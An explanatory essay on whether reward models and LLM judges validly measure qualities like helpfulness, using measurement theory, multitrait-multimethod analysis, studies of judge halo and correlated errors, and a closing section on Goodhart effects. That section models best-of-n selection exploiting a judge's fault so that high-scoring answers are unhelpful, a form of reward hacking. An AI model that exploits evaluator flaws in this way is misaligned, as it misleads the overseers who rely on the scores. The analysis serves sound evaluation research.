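Subtracting one measurement of a quantity from another cancels the true value, so any difference between them must come from error. If the errors are independent and have standard uncertainties *u* and *v* (the typical size of each error), the typical difference is √(*u*² + *v*²), and differences more than twice that size should be rare. If a manufacturer had claimed a standard uncertainty of 0.5 °C for both of Regnault's mercury thermometers, the typical difference would be 0.7 °C. The actual difference at 350 °C was more than nine times as large.

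Žliobaitė applies the same reasoning to trained models with the idea of measurement stability. In an invented example, a company has two chatbots, Brief and Full, whose answers average 100 and 300 words respectively. It also has two reward models, P and Q, which both match 75% of held-out preferences. Both were trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, so a one-point gap in either model corresponds to a predicted preference of 73% for the higher-scoring answer. On 1,000 prompts, P scores Full's answers 0.2 points higher than Brief's on average, while Q scores them 0.4 points lower.

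If the score gap between the chatbots has a standard deviation of 1 point from prompt to prompt, each average has a standard error of about 0.03. The two averages differ by 0.6, about 13 times what this noise would typically produce. The difference also follows a pattern, because P's scores rise relative to Q's by 0.3 points for every extra 100 words. If helpfulness has one value here and both models are supposed to measure it, at least one of them is wrong about which chatbot is better.

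More prompts would not help. With ten prompts, the standard error would have been 0.32, and the company would probably have recognised that P's result was inconclusive. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is ten times smaller but the disagreement about length is just as large, so the company has two opposite results that both look conclusive.

A constant bias would not have affected the comparison, because it cancels when the company subtracts one chatbot's average from the other's. A bias can reverse a comparison only if it varies with something that differs between the things compared, such as length. This is why patterned errors matter more than noise, but a single accuracy figure like 75% doesn't distinguish between them.

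### Inaccurate, or measuring something else?

Two procedures that disagree systematically cannot both be accurate measures of the same quantity, but both might still be accurate if they measure different quantities. Tal argued in 2019 that no possible evidence can settle by itself whether a procedure is inaccurate or the two measure different quantities.

Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, introduces the problem with two thermometers, one placed under the tongue and an infrared one pointed at the forehead. If the first reads 37.0 °C and the second 36.2 °C, the forehead thermometer may be underestimating the patient's internal temperature by 0.8 °C, or it may be giving the correct temperature of the skin. Repeating the readings would not show which, because a systematic error is the same every time. Adding 0.8 °C to the forehead reading would make the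 two agree, but the correction makes sense only if both thermometers are supposed to measure internal temperature.

Tal calls this the common quantity assumption. Scientists have to make it before they can identify a systematic error, but they have to remove systematic errors before they can tell whether two procedures measure the same quantity. The company faces the same circularity with P and Q. P may be overrating long answers, or it may be measuring thoroughness while Q measures convenience. On the causal account of validity, the company should look for the property that makes each model's scores vary, but it still has to decide whether that property is part of helpfulness.

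Jalloh thinks that physicists can partly escape the circle. Physical quantities have dimensions, such as mass or length divided by time, and two quantities cannot be the same if their dimensions differ. Comparing dimensions is therefore a separate test that could refute the common quantity assumption. But it cannot confirm the assumption, since different quantities can have the same dimensions, as energy and torque do. The company also cannot use this test, because nobody has given helpfulness a dimension.

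Under another proposed rule, procedures measure the same quantity if they put objects in the same order. The philosopher Brian Ellis held this view in 1966, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Mercury and alcohol thermometers pass, since whatever is hotter on one is hotter on the other. A water thermometer fails near freezing, where water contracts as it warms. P and Q fail because they rank the two chatbots in opposite orders. However, real instruments sometimes put nearly equal objects in the wrong order, so anyone who uses the rule must first decide which differences in order are errors, which is the question the rule was supposed to answer.

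### Bridgman's way out

In 1927, the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed identifying each concept with the operations used to measure it, a view called operationalism. On this view, a ruler and a timed light pulse strictly measure two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2", so their results could differ without either being wrong (Tal, 2013, *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*). Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name for both as long as the results agreed within experimental error.

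For the company, this would mean replacing helpfulness with helpfulness-P and helpfulness-Q. That removes the contradiction, but it also makes it impossible to find fault with either model, because each is correct by definition about its own quantity. Critics of operationalism objected to this automatic reliability and to the number of concepts that operationalism creates. Regnault's crystal and ordinary-glass thermometers would measure two temperatures, and the 25 summary-scoring models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained with different seeds would measure 25 kinds of summary quality. A customer who wanted a good summary would have no reason to care about any particular kind.

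Bridgman's practical advice is better than his definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports that he warned scientists not to assume that a concept stays unified when they extend it to a new domain, and wanted them to check by experiment. P and Q might agree closely on answers of about 100 words, the length of most of their training data, but disagree on longer ones. The company could then reasonably use one word for what P and Q measure in short answers, but would need new evidence before using it for long ones.

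The physicist Ernst Mach took the less extreme position that there was no fact about which liquid expands most evenly until scientists chose a standard by convention. The company could similarly declare Q its standard. Tal objects that such choices were less arbitrary in practice than Mach's view suggests, since scientists adopted air as the standard after detailed experiments on reproducibility. They also improved their standards gradually, which would be hard to explain if each new standard were only a new convention.

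### Correcting a reading with a model

Tal begins his own answer by distinguishing an instrument's reading from a measurement result. A reading is a state of the instrument, such as the digits on its display, while a result is a claim about the object being measured. Scientists reach that claim by using a model of the whole process, including the instrument and its surroundings. For example, a metal rod expands when heated, so a surveyor who measures with one on a hot day uses the law of thermal expansion to correct the reading.

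The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two requirements for results reached in this way. The assumptions in the model must fit what scientists already believe about the quantity, and the corrected results must agree across different instruments, environments and models. When results disagree, scientists can revise a correction, accept a larger uncertainty, or give up the claim that the instruments measure the same quantity. They choose whichever revision makes the whole set of theories and results most coherent. This view is coherentist because no single instrument or definition serves as the foundation for the rest.

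The company can model its evaluators in the same way, treating each score as helpfulness plus an effect of length plus noise. To estimate the effect of length, it has editors pad Brief's answers with 200 words that add no information. P's scores rise by 0.5 points and Q's do not change. After the company subtracts 0.5 from P's result, Full scores 0.3 points below Brief on P, close to the 0.4 points on Q. If the correction has an uncertainty of 0.1, error could explain the remaining 0.1-point difference between the evaluators. The simplest explanation is that both models respond to roughly the same quality, and P's scores also increase with length.

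The explanation assumes that padding adds no helpfulness. Someone who thinks longer answers reassure customers could say the same experiment shows that P detects reassurance and Q misses it. More editing could not refute this. The company would need either a definition of helpfulness that excludes reassurance or evidence that padding doesn't reassure anyone. Tal is right that the scores alone do not settle which explanation is correct, but the two are not equally good. The reassurance explanation can be tested further, and it becomes harder to defend if customers who receive padded answers are no less anxious.

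### When agreement comes from a shared error

If P and Q had agreed from the start, the company would have had no reason to run the padding experiment. Yet both might have rewarded length. The algebra shows why a comparison would miss this. Suppose that each error contains a common part *b*, so that *e* = *b* + *g* and *f* = *b* + *h*. Then

*x* − *y* = *g* − *h*,

and *b* has disappeared along with the true value. Comparing two procedures can reveal only the errors that they do not share. Averaging P and Q would not remove *b* either, just as adding raters does not correct a mistake that all of them make.

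Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, argues that agreement is much stronger evidence when the procedures depend on different theories. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in several ways. Jean Perrin used Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan used oil drops to measure the charge on a single electron, then divided the known charge on a standard amount of electrons by that value. Brownian motion was only a source of noise in Millikan's experiment. An error in the theory of Brownian motion would therefore have affected the two measurements very differently, and could hardly explain their similar values.

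Isaac concludes that the methods' agreement did not independently test whether matter consists of particles, because they all assumed it. But none of them assumed the value of the constant, so Isaac takes the agreement as evidence that the value reflects a stable feature of the world. This seems a good reply to the worry about common bias, though a bias could still have entered by several routes at once.

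Retraining P with another seed is much closer to Regnault's test than to the work on Avogadro's constant. The two versions share their preference data, their training method and probably their base model, so close agreement between them would be little evidence about biases in the data. Physicists take some precautions against shared errors even with atomic clocks. According to Scientific American's *Is It Time to Redefine Time?*, a road map released in 2024 for redefining the second requires at least three different clocks at different institutions to measure the new standard. This protects against a fault in one laboratory, but not against a mistake they all make.

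### When disagreement is legitimate

Some concepts have no single value to disagree about. Cartwright and Runhardt (2014), in *Measurement*, discuss civil war, which social scientists often define by several criteria, including a minimum number of deaths and appreciable force on both sides. One scholar may count Somalia as being in civil war in a given year while another does not, because they require different numbers of deaths. Cartwright and Runhardt argue that such scholars often don't really disagree, because they are measuring different concepts under the same name.

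They call civil war a Ballung concept. The philosopher Otto Neurath used this German word, which means a concentrated cluster. Cases of civil war resemble one another without all sharing one defining feature. Poverty and social exclusion are concepts of the same kind. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) give disability as another example of a loosely defined concept, since it can mean different things in a description of one person, a policy goal or a psychological theory.

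Cartwright and Runhardt suggest representing such a concept with a table of indicators instead of a single number. But a table usually doesn't give a ranking, unless one of the things compared does best on every indicator. People therefore combine the indicators into an index, and different weights can give different rankings. If experts rated the two chatbots from 1 to 10 on three qualities, their ranking could also depend on the weights.

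| Chatbot | Accuracy | Detail | Clarity | Average, equal weights | Average, clarity counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7.33 | 7.75 |
| Full | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7.67 | 7.25 |

If P learned from students who wanted detail and Q from busy engineers who wanted clarity, the two models could rank the chatbots in opposite orders without either being wrong. In that case the argument from disagreement fails at its second step, because the models do not measure the same quantity. The company should say which quantity it wants, or report the three ratings separately.

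This defence is easy to abuse, because anyone whose evaluator disagrees with another could say afterwards that the two capture different aspects of the same concept. Cartwright and Runhardt also warn that having many measures makes it easier to pick a flattering one. But the company can test whether different weights explain a disagreement. Given two answers that differ only in accuracy, any reward model that gives accuracy some positive weight should score the more accurate one higher. If P and Q rank many such pairs differently, their weights cannot be the reason. Similarly, the extra words in the padding experiment added no accuracy, detail or clarity, so no weighting of those qualities explains why they raised P's scores by 0.5 points.

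Splitting the concept can also turn a confusing disagreement into a useful finding. Cartwright and Runhardt report that studies found a small correlation between civil war and ethnic diversity under some thresholds and none under others. Nicholas Sambanis then defined a narrower category, ethnic civil war, and found evidence that diversity makes this kind of war more likely. Likewise, if P and Q disagree about helpfulness in general, the company may learn more by training separate models for separate qualities, although it would then have to combine their scores to choose a chatbot.

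### When raters hold different values

People may also disagree about what is good even when they agree on the facts. Cartwright and Runhardt's example is the disability-adjusted life year, which combines years lost to early death with years lived with a disability. To calculate it, researchers must decide, for instance, whether five years in full health are worth as much as ten with a serious disability, and more accurate medical records would not settle that question.

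Chatbot raters can also disagree about what makes an answer helpful. Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine. One group of raters values directness, and gives a direct answer 9 and a cautious referral to a doctor 5. Another group of the same size values caution and gives the opposite scores. Both answers average 7, so they look equally helpful, although every rater thinks one is much better. Two reward models, each trained on one group's scores, would differ by 4 points on each answer, but each could be a perfectly accurate measure of its own group's judgement.

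The company can restore a single value by naming the group, as in "helpfulness as these patients judge it". Regnault's test then applies again. If two models trained on the same group's ratings still disagree systematically, differences in what the groups value can't explain the disagreement. The company must still choose whose judgement to follow, but that choice is now separate from the question of whether the evaluator works.

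Michell's objection that attributes like helpfulness may not be quantities would weaken the argument but not defeat it. Larroulet Philippi's *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* examines a similar objection, that scales of happiness and depression may give only an order. If the same is true of helpfulness, the size of the gap between P and Q means little, but they still contradict each other, because one chatbot cannot be both more and less helpful than the other for the same purpose and by the same people's judgement.

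### What an uncertainty statement would look like

The third step of the argument requires stated uncertainties, which developers rarely give for evaluators. An accuracy of 75% on held-out preferences is not a stated uncertainty, because it does not measure how far a particular comparison could be wrong. Physicists report a range with a probability, such as a mass of 20 ± 1 grams with a probability of 68%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example and lists several sources of uncertainty besides random variation, including imperfect corrections and vague definitions.

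For P's comparison of the two chatbots, the company might estimate four sources.

| Source of uncertainty | How to estimate it | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Variation across the 1,000 prompts | 0.03 |
| Correction for length | Padding experiments on other answers | 0.10 |
| Choice of training run | Retraining P with new seeds | 0.10 |
| Definition of helpfulness | Retraining P on ratings collected under other acceptable definitions | 0.20 |

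If the four are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.03² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.20²), or about 0.25. The company can then report that, for prompts like these, Full is less helpful than Brief by 0.3 ± 0.25 points, with a probability of about 68%. It originally found that Full was *more* helpful by 0.2 ± 0.03 points. The new range is eight times as wide. Most of the increase comes from the definition, and further testing on the old labels would not have revealed it.

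The last row should not count when the company compares P with Q under one agreed definition, because otherwise almost any disagreement could be attributed to vagueness. A developer could also make two evaluators compatible by giving both an uncertainty of 5 points, but they would then be useless for choosing between chatbots whose scores differ by less than 1 point. The stated uncertainty has to cover the disagreements that occur while remaining small enough to support the decision.

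The table also omits any bias that every version of P learned from the same preference data. Retraining P would not reveal this bias, and neither would comparing P with Q if Q learned from that data too. To estimate it, the company needs evidence that does not come from preference labels, such as whether customers who received Full's answers solved their problems more often than those who received Brief's.

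## How do researchers test whether measures converge and stay distinct?

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix ("trait" was their word for a construct). Scores for the same construct should correlate across methods, which is convergent evidence. Scores for different constructs should correlate less, which is discriminant evidence. A study that reports only how well a judge agrees with human raters on one criterion provides no discriminant evidence.

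In an invented example, a company has human raters and an LLM judge score 200 chatbot answers for accuracy and for fluency. In the table of correlations among these four sets of scores, the diagonal gives each set's reliability.

| | Human accuracy | Human fluency | Judge accuracy | Judge fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy | 0.80 | | | |
| Human fluency | 0.40 | 0.80 | | |
| Judge accuracy | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.90 | |
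| Judge fluency | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

A report on this judge would probably include only the correlations between its scores and people's ratings, 0.55 for accuracy and 0.50 for fluency, which look respectable. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria.

- Scores for the same construct from different methods should correlate well above zero. At 0.55 and 0.50, they do.
- Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different constructs measured by different methods, which are 0.48 here. Accuracy passes narrowly. For fluency, the margin of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error.
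- They should also be higher than the correlation between different constructs measured by the same method. The human raters pass, at 0.40, but the judge fails badly, at 0.85.
- The constructs should be related in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher compares. Testing this takes at least three constructs, because two constructs have only one relationship.

The judge's fluency and accuracy scores both seem to reflect a single overall assessment of an answer. If they reflected nothing else, the fluency score would predict human accuracy ratings as well as the accuracy score does. The actual figures are close, at 0.48 for the fluency score and 0.55 for the accuracy score. The overall assessment agrees moderately well with human ratings because it reflects general quality, which affects how people rate both fluency and accuracy.

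The company can test this by subtracting. If all the scores are on the same standard scale, the correlation between the human gap (accuracy minus fluency) and the judge's gap is

(0.55 + 0.50 − 0.48 − 0.48) / √((2 − 2 × 0.40)(2 − 2 × 0.85)) = 0.09 / 0.60 = 0.15.

By contrast, the sum of the two human ratings correlates 0.62 with the sum of the judge's scores. Gaps are noisier than sums, but correcting for the reliabilities in the table raises the correlation between gaps from 0.15 to only about 0.32. The company could use this judge to find generally good answers, but not to reliably detect when a new version of the chatbot writes better and gets more facts wrong.

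### Do judges keep their criteria apart?

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a multitrait-multimethod matrix for SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries that several teams had used to validate LLM judges. Three experts had rated 1,700 summaries by 17 models for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The matrix treated each quality as a trait and each expert as a method. When two experts rated the same quality, the rank correlation between their ratings of the models was 0.40 to 0.81. But each expert's own ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as two experts' ratings of coherence (0.69 to 0.81). Xiao and colleagues suspect that the experts were rating the same characteristic when they scored coherence and relevance.

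Fluency looks worse, although the paper discusses it less. One expert's fluency ratings correlated 0.74 with a second expert's relevance ratings but only 0.53 with the second expert's fluency ratings. With only 17 models, a gap of this size could be due to chance. If the gap is real, a judge that matched these fluency labels would partly be matching relevance.

The same problem appeared in G-Eval, an LLM judge with a separate prompt for each quality. When G-Eval used GPT-4, its coherence score correlated 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings and 0.75 with their fluency ratings. Its fluency score correlated only 0.60 with the fluency ratings, so the coherence score tracked them more closely. Another automatic metric, SummaQA, responded only to consistency. Xiao and colleagues therefore preferred it to G-Eval for measuring consistency, even though it agreed slightly less with the experts.

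Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found even less separation on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts that people had sent to chatbots. Four LLM judges compared each answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. We would expect more separation in a rubric with both completeness and conciseness, because adding detail often makes an answer more complete but less concise.

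Feuer and colleagues also measured how much of each judge's overall verdict its five scores could explain. The unexplained share ranged from 26% for GPT-4o-mini to about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with reasoning switched off. A large share suggests that the judge isn't following the rubric, although some of it may come from replies that the software couldn't read and recorded as ties. A small share is harder to interpret, because a judge could produce one either by following the rubric carefully or by basing all five scores on its overall impression.

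When the benchmark converted the verdicts into one rating per model, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. But averaging over many prompts would also raise the percentage by removing noise, so the increase isn't necessarily a fault.

The study had no human scores on the same criteria, so researchers can't tell how much of the 0.93 correlations comes from the judge. Stronger models tend to write answers that are more correct, more complete and better written, so even a perfect judge's scores on different criteria would rise together. Researchers need people to score the same answers with the same rubric to separate the two effects.

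### Halo and the missing comparison

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences separate ratings, and psychologists have documented it in human raters for a century. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured it in 12 LLM judges from four providers. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The judges scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on five competencies.

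Good writers tend to do well on all five competencies, so the raw correlations between scores can't measure halo. Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency, then measured halo as the correlation between the prediction errors for different competencies. If a judge scores an essay's grammar, argument and structure all higher than the model predicts, the errors rise together.

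This residual halo averaged 0.264 across the judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The human average was 0.148, a gap of 0.116, which is just over the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. However, the human figure came from trained raters scoring English essays on a different rubric. Those raters showed almost no halo on one set of essays and about 0.26 on another, so the choice of essays alone could produce a gap as large as the one between judges and people.

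The result reversed when Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and analysed the judges and raters together.

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

A school that had relied on the original comparison might have rejected LLM judges for a fault that its own raters have at least as badly. The reversal isn't conclusive either. The same human raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when the judges were included. This is likely because 11 judges outnumber two people, so the estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' opinion. If a human rater likes an essay more than the judges do, all of that rater's scores for it will be higher than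 predicted, which looks like halo even if the rater considered each trait separately. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved and acknowledges running the second comparison only after seeing the first result.

In a test of six cheaper judges, scoring each competency in a separate request reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. This improvement is inexpensive, but low halo alone doesn't show that a judge measures the competencies, because a judge that scored each one at random would have no halo. When Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring one criterion at a time, the raw scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

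A multitrait-multimethod matrix also doesn't show how strict a judge is, because correlations don't measure strictness. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all correlated between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human totals for the Portuguese essays. But on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference and the strictest averaged 189 below it.

### Twenty-five models and five traits

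Agreement between human and LLM ratings can also differ greatly from one construct to another, even with the same judges and responses. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, collected 2,500 responses from 25 language models. Three LLM judges rated the responses on five traits, but no judge rated models from its own developer. In addition, 151 people rated 300 of the responses. For single responses, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference (going along with the user's framing) to 0.60 for guardedness (caution and refusal). Averaging the ratings for each model removed some noise and raised all the correlations.

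| Trait | Agreement among people | Agreement among judges | People and judges, averaged per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Verbosity | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Deference | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The first two columns are intraclass correlations, which measure how closely raters' scores match. They help to show how much of the difference between traits is noise. Given these reliabilities, even if people and judges were rating the same thing, their ratings of single responses would correlate at most about 0.63 on guardedness and 0.34 on deference. The human–judge correlation was close to this limit for guardedness but less than half of it for deference, so noise does not explain the whole difference between the traits. All the human–judge correlations in the table may be somewhat inflated,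 because Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover the full range of the judges' scores.

Noise matters more for another of the study's findings. The judges' average verbosity ratings for each model correlated 0.87 with the length of its answers, while people's correlated 0.44. Contreras takes this to show that LLM judges reduce verbosity to length. But the reliability of the human averages was only 0.31, so they could hardly correlate above 0.56 with anything. Correcting for this raises the human figure to about 0.79, much closer to the judges' 0.87.

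The 25 models also completed a questionnaire about their own behaviour. For responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them), these self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's. Validating the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would therefore have produced convergent evidence that largely disappears when people do the rating. An earlier version of the paper concluded that something must influence both the self-descriptions and the judges' ratings but not people's ratings. After correcting a scoring error, Contreras calls the pattern suggestive, because 25 models are too few to rule out chance.

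### Why another LLM judge adds little

Researchers often use a panel of LLMs as the second method. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), four LLMs, three of them from different model families than the main judge, rated the empathy of 50 conversations without seeing the judge's nine-part rubric. Their average rating correlated 0.75 with the rubric scores, which the paper presents as a check on construct validity. This is good evidence that the scores don't depend on one judge's idiosyncrasies, but weak evidence that they measure empathy, because all the models might rate conversations higher for the same reassuring phrases.

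Shared errors among LLMs are easiest to measure on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some overlap is natural because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others.

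Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' differences from human ratings were again strongly correlated.

They then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. For example, if a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, a weaker model might be right on 60, including 56 that the judge also gets right, and give the same wrong answer as the judge on another 10. The judge would mark 66 of its answers correct. A stronger model might be right on 90, including 77 that the judge also gets right, and give the same wrong answer as the judge on another four. The judge would mark 81 of its answers correct. The measured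 gap between the two models would be 15 points instead of the true 30.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the team designed CAPA, a measure that adjusts for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, but defines it as the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option.

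Without an answer key, nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. A model's score from a judge correlated with its similarity to that judge at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since better models deserve higher scores and also resemble capable judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

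Goel and colleagues found in a separate comparison of 130 models that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the trend continues, panels of leading models will provide less independent evidence as the models improve.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), reports the same pattern in newer judges. The paper converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges:

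effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were correct about 92% of the time on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

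Ignoring this dependence can make developers overconfident. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, a developer might treat the votes as 1,000 separate observations. In one category of prompts, counting votes separately made one set of answers look significantly better in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when Hossain and colleagues counted each pair once.

A panel's accuracy depends on more than the independence of its judges. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six leading models raised its effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only the three leading models from different companies was more accurate, at 93.3%.

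The correlation of 0.56 may also be too high, because a wrong label makes all the judges that answered correctly appear to share an error. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong, and that each judge is right on 97% of the pairs and errs independently of the others. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would correlate 0.59, because all three would usually disagree with the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the result for the ten weaker judges, but those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels matter much less. Wrong answer keys could also exaggerate the similarity between the most accurate models in the two earlier studies.

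Using a different type of model doesn't necessarily make judges' errors independent. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. When Jev was confident and wrong, three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. On all seven item sets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, while kappa between human raters was 0.50.

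Rao and Callison-Burch point out that noisy labels or a shared tendency to score strictly could also produce this pattern. Jev and all three LLM judges gave lower average scores than people did on six of the seven sets. A developer could correct a constant difference in strictness by shifting the scores, but that would not fix a shared misunderstanding of the rubric.

### What would count as an independent method?

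Campbell and Fiske placed reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Running the same judge twice tests reliability. Comparing it with a judge from another company is a slightly stronger test, but if both learned from similar text and preference data, their agreement is still closer to reliability than to validity.

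A method is independent of the judge if its errors have different causes from the judge's. For example, a developer can test code by running it on inputs with known outputs, and an expert can check a factual answer by looking up each claim in a reliable source without seeing the judge's score. The tests may miss a rare bug, and the expert may misread a source, but neither is more likely to make a mistake just because an answer is written in a style that LLMs prefer.

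Human ratings are only partly independent of an LLM judge's scores, since both may be higher for polished writing. Agreement between them is stronger evidence of validity when the raters have time and information that the judge lacks.

Researchers can test whether the two methods are independent by measuring how strongly their errors correlate on items with trusted answers. They also need items that are high on one construct and low on the other, such as fluent answers with false claims and clumsy answers that are correct. In the invented matrix, a third method of measuring accuracy, such as checking claims against sources, would be more informative than a second LLM judge. If the judge's fluency score predicted the results of those checks just as well as its accuracy score did, the company would know that the problem wasn't confusion among its human raters.

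For helpfulness, the company could record whether customers completed their tasks. Completion also depends on customers' skill and patience, so this measure would be noisy, and the judge's scores might correlate only 0.35 with it. Two LLM judges might correlate 0.75 with each other. The 0.35 would still be better evidence that the judge measures helpfulness, because a shared bias toward certain phrases could explain the 0.75, but those phrases would not help customers complete their tasks.

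## Does label agreement hold up once the evaluator is optimised against?

A validation study uses answers collected before anyone acted on the scores. Suppose the company's judge does fairly well in such a study, with scores that correlate 0.6 with helpfulness, and the company starts using it to improve the chatbot. The company can have the chatbot write many answers to each prompt and send the customer the highest-scoring one, which is called best-of-*n* selection. It can also train the chatbot on the scores by reinforcement learning.

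Whether the developer uses the evaluator to select answers or to train the chatbot, customers stop receiving answers like the ones in the study. An answer can score unusually high because it is very helpful or because the evaluator overrates it, and selecting for high scores favours both kinds. Training can go further than selection by turning a reply that the original chatbot would have written once in a million attempts into its usual reply, and the held-out labels almost certainly included nothing like it. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How much goes wrong depends on the evaluator's errors and on how hard the developer optimises.

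### The best of a hundred answers

In the simplest model, the score *S* and the construct *C* are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If they are also jointly normal, then

*C* = 0.6*S* + 0.8*U*,

where *U* is independent of the score. Choosing an answer by its score therefore does nothing to *U*, and the winner's expected construct value is 0.6 times its expected score. The highest of 100 independent scores averages 2.51, so the winner's helpfulness averages 1.50.

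The winning answer is more helpful than the average answer, which has a helpfulness of 0. A perfect judge would have reached 2.51, so this judge achieves 60% of the possible gain. The winner's score is about 1.0 higher than its helpfulness. Searching more answers widens this gap but always makes the winner more helpful.

That last result depends on scores relating to helpfulness in the same way at the extremes as in the middle. Suppose instead that one answer in 200 triggers a fault in the judge and scores 5 although its helpfulness is −2. The correlation across all answers drops only from 0.60 to 0.51, and a held-out set of 200 answers has a 37% chance of containing no such answer.

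| Answers per prompt | Winner's score, no fault | Winner's helpfulness, no fault | Winner's helpfulness, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | −1.97 |

With 100 answers per prompt, 39% of prompts have at least one answer that exploits the judge's fault, and the judge picks such an answer. With 1,000, nearly all prompts have one. The judge's agreement with the labels is the same in every row because the judge does not change.

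### Agreement within a single prompt

Best-of-*n* selection compares answers to the same prompt, so this calculation needs the correlation within prompts. Developers usually report the correlation across the whole dataset. A judge can get a high correlation across the dataset by predicting which prompts tend to receive good answers, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

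*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared a judge's overall agreement with reference scores to its agreement among answers to the same prompt. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, leaving 26% and 19% within prompts. By these figures, within-prompt agreement contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, of the overall 0.47.

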